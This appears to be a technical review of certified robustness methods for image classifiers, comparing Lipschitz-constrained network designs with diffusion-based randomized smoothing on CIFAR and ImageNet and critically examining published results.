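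Parameterization builds the constraint into the layer. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a weight matrix with no singular value above 1, so ordinary gradient descent works. Training has to evaluate and differentiate the formula at every step, but most layers can store the resulting weight matrix afterwards and run at normal speed.

The third option changes the optimizer. Training starts from an orthogonal W, and each update multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix, so W stays in the set, or manifold, of orthogonal matrices. There is no formula to differentiate, but a naive version needs a matrix exponential for each update, which takes a lot of compute.

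### What the layer formulas cost

Researchers have proposed at least ten parameterizations, and the table lists five that show the main trade-offs. There, A = θ − θᵀ, and D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

| Layer | Formula for a dense layer | Keeps lengths exactly? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Yes | Inverting a full-size matrix at each training step |
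| Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Only with infinitely many terms | One more convolution per term, for every input, even after training |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | W = θD^(−1/2) | No, may shrink them | One matrix product, and some lost signal |
| SDP-based (SLL) | x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b) | No, may shrink them | The same product, and two multiplications per input |
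| Block reflector (BRO) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Yes | Inverting a smaller matrix; many orthogonal matrices are out of reach |

Cayley and SOC both start from a matrix A that changes sign when transposed. In two dimensions, such a matrix is determined by a single number a. The SOC series is the matrix exponential of A and rotates the plane by the angle a, while the Cayley formula rotates it by 2·arctan(a).

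AOL rescales the weight matrix θ to θD^(−1/2), where D is always large enough that the result cannot lengthen a vector. If the columns of θ are at right angles, the result preserves length exactly. (Two of the papers discussed below print the exponent as −1, which can't be right because it would turn a 1×1 weight of 0.5 into 2.) SLL uses the same D in a layer that subtracts a correction from its input. Each ReLU unit in the layer passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 0 or 1. The layer therefore acts locally as the identity matrix minus twice a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and so cannot stretch anything.

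BRO constructs W as a reflection. If V has m rows and n columns, W reverses the n directions that V's columns span and leaves the m − n perpendicular directions unchanged. V must have fewer columns than rows, since a square V would reverse every direction and give W = −I regardless of training. A smaller n also reduces computation, because the matrix to invert is only n by n. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues cut the time per epoch of one network from 2.8 to 1.6 minutes by reducing n from m/2 to m/8, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

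The choice of formula made only a small difference to certified accuracy when *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of dense layer in the same CIFAR-10 network. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 75.4% for AOL to 78.1% for two exactly orthogonal layers, one using the matrix exponential and the other Cholesky decomposition. The Cholesky version took 32 seconds per epoch, compared with 38 for Cayley and 51 for the matrix exponential.

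### Why convolutions are harder than dense layers

A convolution is a linear map that slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across a stack of feature maps called channels. With 588 channels of 16 by 16 values, a size that matters for the ImageNet designs below, the input has 150,528 values, and the map's full matrix would have 23 billion entries. A 3×3 kernel determines all of them with about 3 million weights. Making the kernel's slices orthogonal does not make the whole map orthogonal.

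The usual solution is a Fourier transform. If the picture wraps around at its edges, the transform splits the convolution into one matrix per frequency, here 256 matrices of 588 by 588. The convolution preserves length if and only if every one of these matrices does, so Cayley or BRO can orthogonalize each one as it would a dense layer. This takes up to 256 times as much computation as orthogonalizing one dense layer of the same width, although symmetry roughly halves it. The orthogonalized kernel generally spreads over the whole picture, so the network has to transform each layer's input to frequencies and its output back. The arithmetic also uses complex numbers, which GPUs handle poorly at low precision.

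SOC avoids the transform by applying the convolution repeatedly, but this slows classification. In the widest network that Lai and colleagues timed on CIFAR-100, SOC trained slightly faster than BRO but took nearly eight times as long to classify images. LOT, a layer that computes a matrix square root by iteration, took almost five times as long as BRO to train. Its iteration could fail to converge, which left the layer non-orthogonal.

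A penalty is much easier to apply here than a manifold optimizer. Power iteration needs only the convolution itself, and it converges quickly because kernels are small. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold optimizer that works directly on convolution kernels, and call this an open question.

### Activations that preserve length

A network needs a nonlinear function between its linear layers. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards information that later layers cannot restore if the network's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1.

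The absolute value is an example of this loss, since a ReLU network can compute it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer copies x into two units, one with its sign reversed, and the second adds the results. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant of |x| is 1. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which halves any margin built from it.

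MaxMin, also known as MinMax, replaces ReLU in most of these networks. It takes values in pairs and puts the larger one first. Since this only reorders the numbers, it preserves the vector's length. For example, a network can compute |x| by mapping x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), applying MaxMin to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying the first value minus the second by 1/√2. Each of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

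Taking absolute values can replace MaxMin and needs less computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) apply the absolute value to a fixed share β of the channels and leave the rest unchanged. They prove that MaxMin is the β = 0.5 version with a 45-degree rotation before it and the reverse rotation after it. Orthogonal layers can learn those rotations, so the replacement loses no expressive power. In their tests β = 0.75 did best, but on CIFAR-10 it improved certified accuracy over MaxMin by only half a percentage point.

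Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that, even with ReLU, 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that outputs a single number. The layers of these networks add a correction to their input, as SLL does.

### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the dominant design in ordinary image classification, cut a picture into patches and represent each as a vector, or token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. It computes the weights by multiplying tokens together and applying softmax, which turns the products into positive numbers that sum to 1. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

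Suppose a self-attention layer's learned weights are all 1 and its input is two single-number tokens, u and t. The output for the first token is an average of u and t, with softmax weights that depend on u² and ut. At u = 0, the softmax weights are equal and the output is t/2. A small increase in u then raises the output by about 1/2 + t²/4 times as much. This factor is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. Pixel values are bounded, so a bound exists for any particular network, but it can be far too large to certify anything. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem when the values in a token are nearly equal.

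Several groups have built attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant. In their 2023 LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues used such layers in a network that certified 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 66.9% for their convolutional network. Replacing attention with an average whose weights stay fixed after training gave 63.3%. They attribute the attention network's lower result to loose bounds on its attention layers.

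### Losses that buy margin

A 1-Lipschitz network gives valid certificates even before training, but after ordinary training the certified radii may be close to zero. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class, and it does not depend on the radius to be certified.

GloRo adds an artificial class that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the extra class gets the score

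f⊥(x) = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + ε·Kᵢⱼ over all other classes i.

The extra class's score is the highest that any other class could reach relative to j under an attack of size ε. The prediction is certified exactly when j still has the top score. At ε = 36/255 with Kᵢⱼ = √2, 0.20 is added to the runner-up's score. If the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.9, the extra class scores 3.1 and the prediction is not certified. If they are 3.0 and 2.7, the extra class scores 2.9 and the prediction is certified. Training with cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, encourages a wider margin or a lower Kᵢⱼ.

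Only the strongest rival class affects the extra class, which is a problem when there are many classes because weakening one rival can make another the strongest. Hu and colleagues found that in the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of training images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it changed for about 10%.

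Their replacement, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), gives every wrong class its own bonus. For an image with true class y, it first computes the radius already certified against each class i,

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/K_yᵢ,

and then limits this to the range from 0 to ε, which gives ε̃ᵢ. The loss is cross-entropy with ε̃ᵢ·K_yᵢ added to each wrong class's score. If class i beats the true class, its bonus is zero and the loss only works on getting the label right. If the true class leads by less than the target, the bonus exactly cancels the lead, so the loss sees a tie and keeps pushing. Past the target, the bonus stops growing and the pressure fades. The optimizer has to treat ε̃ᵢ as a constant, since otherwise fᵢ would cancel out of the formula and the loss could not push it down. EMMA's advantage over GloRo's earlier loss was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and over a point on Tiny-ImageNet. The training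 radius starts at a tenth of the test radius and rises to twice its size.

Lai and colleagues worry about the opposite waste, effort spent on images that are already safe. They argue that Lipschitz networks lack the capacity for large margins everywhere. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the softmax probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by a temperature T. (This β has nothing to do with the share of channels above.) The offset demands a margin, and the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the weight of images that have one. At the usual β = 5 it falls from 0.59 at p = 0.1 to 0.03 at p = 0.5.

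On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. An older loss that rewards margin reached 0.275, with radii spread less evenly. The annealing itself may contribute little to the improvement. Raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.24 points and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. The offset and temperature, which Lai and colleagues adapted from the loss used with AOL, probably account for most of the gain.

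### LiResNet

Ordinary deep networks rely on residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers. The skip connection (the "x +") makes deep networks trainable but loosens the Lipschitz bound. If g has constant K, the block's bound is 1 + K, which is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction where g stretches most, and in high-dimensional spaces they are usually close to perpendicular. The bounds multiply across blocks, so with K = 1, twelve blocks give a bound of 4,096.

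Hu and colleagues made g a single convolution with no activation inside:

r(x) = x + conv(x).

The block is still linear when the convolution's input is added to its output. Adding 1 to the centre weight that connects each channel to itself turns the block into one ordinary convolution, and power iteration then estimates the Lipschitz constant of the whole block. A MaxMin activation after each block supplies the nonlinearity.

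Since the block can only compute what a plain convolution can, its benefit has to come from easier training. On CIFAR-10, with the same loss and width, certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Conventional residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The ImageNet version cuts a 224×224 picture into a 16×16 grid of patches and turns the 588 colour values in each patch into 588 channels. These pass through twelve linear residual blocks, two layers that condense the result into 4,096 features, and a final layer that scores the classes. The network controls its Lipschitz constant with GloRo's penalty, partly because the orthogonal convolutions of the time did not easily fit in memory at this image size. It has 86 million parameters and gave the first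 deterministic ℓ2 certificates on full ImageNet, covering 35% of validation images at a radius of 36/255.

### Dense layers and more data

The *Recipe* paper begins by noting that these networks underfit. LiResNet could not memorise CIFAR-10's training images, and adding more blocks soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues instead added eight dense layers of 2,048 units after the convolutions. Such layers tend to overfit in an ordinary network, but the Lipschitz limit prevents most of that.

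A Cholesky decomposition makes each dense layer orthogonal. For a square matrix V, it finds a lower triangular matrix C with CCᵀ = VVᵀ, so W = C⁻¹V is orthogonal. Applying this to I + V instead of V gives the layer a built-in skip connection. The convolutions still use the penalty, because orthogonalizing them would require the Fourier transforms again.

On CIFAR-10, the extra dense layers raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%. It rose to 75.6% when those layers and the one before them were made orthogonal, and to 78.1% with better use of synthetic training images. Hu and colleagues generated these images with a diffusion model, discarded the fifth that a separate classifier rated least convincing, and trained on three synthetic images for every real one. Training on synthetic images alone did worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that synthetic images help because they are easier,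 so the network uses less of its capacity on outliers. The ImageNet model used 2 million synthetic images.

### BRONet

BRONet keeps this plan but replaces many of the penalized convolutions with block reflectors. The ImageNet version has fourteen convolutional layers of 588 channels after the patch layer. The first six still use the penalty, because Lai and colleagues found that early layers benefit from looser control. The other eight use BRO with n = m/2.

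BRONet also drops LiResNet's learned layer for shrinking the feature maps. Instead, it divides each map into patches and replaces every patch with its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares. This step cannot magnify a change in its input, and it preserves the total ℓ2 norm of the features. Eight Cholesky-orthogonal dense layers follow. The training loss combines logit annealing with EMMA, which the penalized layers still need.

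### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* abandons convolutions, penalties and parameterizations together, which let its designers train networks of one and two billion parameters. Each block computes

Y = Rᵀ S(R(X + p)), followed by Z = β-Abs(MY + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, p is a learned pattern that marks position, b is a bias, and β-Abs is the partial absolute value. S, the spatial shift, moves a sixteenth of the channels one step in each of four directions (up, down, left and right), with wraparound at the edges. The other three quarters don't move. S has no weights, but it is the only part of the block that carries information between positions. Removing it lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%.

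A theorem about single-channel convolutions with wraparound edges motivates this change. If such a convolution preserves the distance between every two inputs, its kernel must have exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. Preserving distances requires the kernel to be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with two or more non-zero weights can't meet this condition, because it can be shifted until only the last non-zero weight of one copy overlaps the first non-zero weight of the other, and the product of those two weights would have to be zero.

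The paper states the theorem for maps of any size, which is slightly too broad. On a map three values wide, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves length, because its shifted copies wrap around the edge and overlap a second time. For a k×k kernel, the theorem holds once the map is at least 2k − 1 values wide and high, or 5 for a 3×3 kernel, so the exception hardly matters in practice. The theorem does not rule out orthogonal convolutions that mix channels. BRO's convolutions are orthogonal without being shifts, and RᵀSR is also a convolution that mixes channels.

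R and M are square matrices with no kernels, so a manifold optimizer can train them. Each update has the form

W ← W·exp(A),

where A is a small matrix that the optimizer computes from the gradient and the learning rate. A changes sign when transposed, so exp(A) is orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly would be too slow, but at typical learning rates A is tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. If the root of A's summed squared entries is below 0.05, the optimizer uses I + A + A²/2. It adds a third-power term up to 0.25 and a fourth-power term up to 1, and beyond that computes the exponential in full. SOC uses the same series, but on a whole weight matrix instead of a small update, so it needs more terms.

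The shortened series does not keep W exactly orthogonal. With the two-power version, W's squared stretch can grow by at most a factor of 1 + 0.05⁴/4 per update, or less than two parts in a million. Over a thousand updates, the Lipschitz constant could rise by nearly 0.1% per matrix. To stop this error from accumulating, the optimizer replaces each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch.

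LipNeXt also has to adapt Lookahead, a common method for stabilizing training that periodically averages the current weights with older ones, because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. It returns to the older weights and applies half the sum of the updates made since then, which gives almost the same result as averaging and keeps the matrices orthogonal.

A one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100 GPUs, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. BRONet's Fourier transforms cannot take full advantage of this format, and LiResNet's training sometimes overflowed in it. However, Brau and colleagues point out that at low precision, the claim that the Lipschitz constant is 1 depends on rounding errors throughout training as well as in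 the final certificate.

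## Certified accuracy measured on ImageNet

In 2022, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at a radius of 1. A 2025 paper reports 74% and 64% at the same radii, but on only 100 test images. Lipschitz networks, whose proofs have no sampling error, have reached 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at 1. Most of these figures come from classifiers tuned for one radius, and no single classifier achieves all of them.

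### The 2022 diffusion result

Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 images at each of three noise levels. The first row of the table gives the best figure published for any earlier smoothing method at each radius.

| Classifier | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method at each radius | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
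| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At radii 0.5 and 1, the new method leads by 14 and 10 points. Carlini and colleagues claim it leads up to a radius of 2, but in their own table DRT, a 2021 method that trains an ensemble of classifiers, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. With 1,000 test images, differences of one or two points are within sampling error, so the two methods are effectively tied at those radii. At radius 3, DRT leads by 10 points (the text of the paper gives 7).

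The headline series of 71.1%, 54.3% and 29.5% takes each number from a different row, so no single classifier achieves all three. The σ = 0.25 classifier reaches 71.1% but has no certificates at radius 1. A classifier with certificates at radius 2 has only 60.0% clean accuracy and 50.0% at radius 0.5. The comparison with earlier methods is still fair, because their figures are also the best of the same three noise levels.

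At σ = 1, the diffusion method has higher clean accuracy than DRT (60.0% against 49.8%) but certifies far fewer images at radius 3. It falls behind at large radii because they require almost unanimous votes. With 10,000 noisy copies, a certificate of 3σ allows at most three dissenting votes. A denoiser that usually preserves the object is good enough for clean accuracy, but it fails far too often to certify such a large radius.

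Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models hallucinate when the noise is very heavy, so that the denoised picture contains features of another class. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) provides some evidence by sorting the method's errors on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. No label received a clear majority of the votes for 43.8% of test images, and a wrong label received one for only 7.6%. If the denoiser hallucinates, its hallucinations mostly seem to vary between noisy copies of the same image.

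Sample size may also explain part of the deficit. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image, which allows about 100 dissenting votes for a certificate of 3σ. That is 0.1% of the total instead of 0.03%, so certifying a radius of 3 was easier for any earlier method that followed their sampling.

### How much the classifier contributes

Three groups put different classifiers behind the same 552-million-parameter diffusion model, so their results show how much the choice of classifier matters. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 67.8% with the large BEiT model that Carlini and colleagues used. It was 62% with a smaller BEiT-v2 model in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, and 52.2% with a transformer that Jeong and Shin took from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. At σ = 1, the clean accuracies were 60.0%, 59%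 and 30.6%, in the same order.

These differences are larger than most of the improvements that later methods report, and they change the meaning of the 2022 result. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ran one-step denoising with a standard ResNet-110 and reached 45.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 60.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. The diffusion denoiser alone did not beat classifiers trained specially for smoothing. It helped by making large pretrained classifiers, which were much better, usable for smoothing.

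Better diffusion models also mattered. Kyungmin Lee tried the same idea in 2021 and reached 41% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of that time were too weak.

### Making the votes agree

Most successors, including DensePure (2022), try to make the votes more consistent. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, DensePure runs a multi-step diffusion chain on each noisy copy several times, with different random seeds. The classifier labels every result, and the majority label becomes that copy's single vote.

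If each run has a 90% chance of giving the right label, a majority of five independent runs is right 99.1% of the time, which raises the radius at σ = 1 from 1.28 to 2.38. However, the inner vote lowers accuracy on difficult images. With two rival labels and a 40% chance that each run is right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that going from one inner vote to five on ImageNet raised DensePure's certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy. The paper also reports that extra denoising steps reduce clean accuracy.

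Zhang and colleagues state that DensePure does much better than one-step denoising but requires far more computation. One-step denoising takes about nine minutes per certified image, nearly all of it in the diffusion model. Running ten steps with each of ten seeds would take about 15 hours per image.

DiffSmooth, the method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, repeats only the classification step, which takes less compute than denoising. It denoises each noisy copy of an image once, makes several versions of the result with fresh, weaker noise, and averages the classifier's confidence over them. The label with the highest average becomes that copy's vote. Because the classifier must handle noisy images, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT on noisy ImageNet images for 30 epochs.

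DiffSmooth's second round of noise is essential. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, an existing classifier trained for smoothing with extra data had a certified accuracy of 63.2% without a denoiser. Smoothing-trained classifiers behind a diffusion denoiser reached only 55.0%, presumably because they were trained on noisy images and the denoiser had removed the noise. DiffSmooth added some noise back after denoising and reached 65.6%.

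Zhang and colleagues report that DiffSmooth reaches 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, up from an earlier best of 36.0%, and 48.2% at radius 1, up from 42.2%. A classifier cannot certify more images at radius 1.5 than at radius 1, so the two results must come from different classifiers, presumably BEiT for the first and ResNet-50 for the second. The 36.0% baseline is also low, since DRT had already certified 39.8% at that radius but is not among the eight methods they compare against. The fairest comparison is probably with the 38.1% that Carlini and colleagues got from BEiT. The gain would still be about 15 points, and DiffSmooth used smaller input images.

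*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* changes how the classifier is trained but keeps the same certification procedure. A one-step denoiser subtracts its estimate of the noise, so the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in that estimate. The classifier was not originally trained on images with this kind of error. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on randomly chosen denoised images, but the 2025 method uses harder examples. For each training image, it samples noise, takes one gradient step on the noise to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and trains the classifier on the result.

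| BEiT-v2 classifier | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

These would be the best ImageNet results at several radii if they held up on a larger sample. With 100 test images, each percentage point is one image and the standard error is 4 to 5 points. Adversarial noise gives six more certified images than random noise at radius 0.5 and one more at radius 2. Even if both classifiers were tested on the same images and the random-noise classifier did better on none of them, a difference of six would arise by chance about one time in 30. The total gain from fine-tuning is 10 to 16 images at every radius, which is harder to attribute to chance. The classifier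 has 87 million parameters, against 305 million for the one Carlini and colleagues used, so the same training might help a larger model more.

### One classifier for several radii

Several groups tried picking the noise level σ separately for each image instead of using one level for all of them, but Jeong and Shin note that later work found the resulting certificates invalid. The standard proof assumes that σ is the same for the original and the attacked image, and an attacker may be able to change which σ the system picks.

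Jeong and Shin instead use a cascade that starts at the highest noise level and accepts any label that wins more than half of the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

An attack can change a cascade's answer only by breaking the majority at the level that answered or by creating a majority for a wrong label at an earlier level that abstained. The certified radius is the smaller of the distances certified against these two changes. For example, suppose a cascade uses σ = 1 and then σ = 0.25. At σ = 1 no label has a majority, and the most frequent wrong label gets 20% of the votes. At σ = 0.25 the correct label gets 99%, which would certify a radius of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The wrong label at the first level cannot reach a majority until the attack exceeds 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84, so the cascade certifies 0.58. If that label had 40% of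 the votes, the second distance would be 0.25, and the cascade would certify only 0.25.

| CLIP-pretrained classifier | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 alone | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 alone | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| σ = 1 alone | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of all three | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
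| Cascade with fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

The cascade beats σ = 1 alone at every radius and more than doubles its clean accuracy. The rest of the field reports the best single noise level at each radius, which gives 61.4%, 38.6%, 23.6% and 12.6%. The better cascade is 17 points lower than this at radius 0.5 and 11 points lower at radius 1. This gap is roughly the accuracy lost by using one real classifier for all the radii, and the published headline figures don't include that loss.

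The last row of the table uses a diffusion model that Jeong and Shin fine-tuned. The training rewards denoised images that the classifier labels correctly and penalises the model when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label. Such agreement is especially harmful in a cascade, because a confident mistake at high noise stops the search before it reaches the more accurate levels.

An image that goes through all three levels needs about 30,000 noisy copies. Jeong and Shin also tried using 100 copies per level and passing every abstention to the ordinary classifier. This gave 83.2% accuracy, 2 points below the ordinary classifier alone, but answers from the ordinary classifier carry no certificate.

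*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* adapts to the input by starting a diffusion chain from pure noise and using noisy views of the input to guide the chain towards an image. Methods from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one input can influence a random output, bound how far an attack can shift the result. The paper tests noise levels of 1, 1.5 and 2 with the large BEiT classifier. A version with only guided denoising steps had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. The test used 250 images, each from a different class, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

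### A fast method whose certificates do not hold

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report certifying 58.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1. Their method takes 10.8 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for ordinary sampling, and uses neither a denoiser nor a classifier trained on noise. It does not preserve the formal guarantee of randomized smoothing, although they state that it does.

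The method runs the network once, on the clean image, and computes how its internal features respond to tiny changes. It assumes that this response stays linear under the full smoothing noise, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores. The Laplace bridge formula converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, and uses that count to calculate the usual confidence bound and radius.

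The confidence bound therefore covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues justify the linear step for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a 224×224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 194. Their main theorem bounds the error from the later step, from Gaussian to Dirichlet, only when the scores vary little, and the bound includes a constant that they do not calculate. The method subtracts neither approximation error from the radius.

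This fails, for example, for a network that gives constant scores within a distance of 0.01 of some picture and a different label everywhere else. Because the scores do not change near the picture, the method finds almost no variation there and can certify a radius of nearly 1.9 at σ = 0.5, even though an adversarial example exists just beyond 0.01.

The problem also appears in the paper's results. For ImageNet classifiers trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 found a majority for the correct label on 0.4% of images, while the paper reports a majority on 67.0% with the new method. Both results depend on pA, the probability that the network gives the correct label to a noisy copy. With 100,000 copies, direct sampling measures pA to within about half a percentage point. If both rows describe the same network, as the table implies, nearly all of the new method's certificates use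 a false value of pA.

Treating the approximation as the classifier does not make the certificate apply to its answers either. The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between noisy copies of a picture and noisy copies of its attacked version. This method builds a new linear model at every picture, and that model can change abruptly from one picture to the next.

Lin and colleagues also list results for methods that do use real samples. The best of these on ImageNet is UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise. Its certified accuracy is 58.9% at radius 0.5 and 50.1% at radius 1, both below what Carlini and colleagues reached in 2022 at the same noise level.

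### Lipschitz networks beside smoothing

The next table covers both families. All the smoothing classifiers use pretrained models. In the "generated" rows, the training set also includes images from a diffusion model. A run is one pass through the whole pipeline, including any denoiser.

| Classifier | Radius | Clean | Certified | Standard error (points) | Extra data | Runs per certificate | Test images |
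|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 1.4 | Pretraining | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| LiResNet | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 36/255 | 49.0% | 38.3% | 0.2 | Generated | 1 | 50,000 |
| BRONet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |
| BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 0.2 | Generated | 1 | 50,000 |
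| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 1.6 | Pretraining | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| The same with BEiT-v2, fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 1 | 79% | 64% | 4.8 | Pretraining | 10,100 | 100 |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |
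| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.2 | None | 1 | 50,000 |

In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over earlier work at 36/255. This holds for networks trained only on ImageNet. When BRONet is also trained on generated images, it is only half a point behind LipNeXt, with 86 million parameters instead of 2 billion.

LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 7.7 points higher than that of BRONet without generated images, and its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher. LipNeXt correctly labels about 16 of every 100 test images without being able to certify them at 36/255.

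The improvement at radius 1 is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%. As with smoothing, the best results at different radii come from different classifiers. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii 36/255 and 1 because the second is about seven times the first. For each network, they let the training radius rise to 1.5 times the test radius. The network for radius 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one for 36/255.

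### Width, depth and data

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from more parameters. To test whether LipNeXt gains more, Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Width, at depth 32 | Certified at ε = 1 | Depth, at width 2,048 | Certified at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
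| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Increasing the width helps over the whole range. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so each row on the left has twice as many parameters as the one above, from 64 million to 1 billion, and each doubling adds about 1.8 points. Increasing the depth stops helping at about 64 blocks. When Hu and colleagues held the size at 1 billion parameters and traded width against depth, 32 blocks did best with 30.0%, but the other four shapes were within 1.4 points.

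On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe the gains as non-saturating, which is fair in the range they tested, but the gains are small. At 1.3 points per doubling, LipNeXt would need about 25 more doublings to match the 54.3% certified accuracy that smoothing reached at radius 1 in 2022. This extrapolation is not a literal forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not close the gap.

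The other possible limit on certified accuracy is the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. When Hu and colleagues made the network even larger, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images stops carrying over to new images because there are too few training images.

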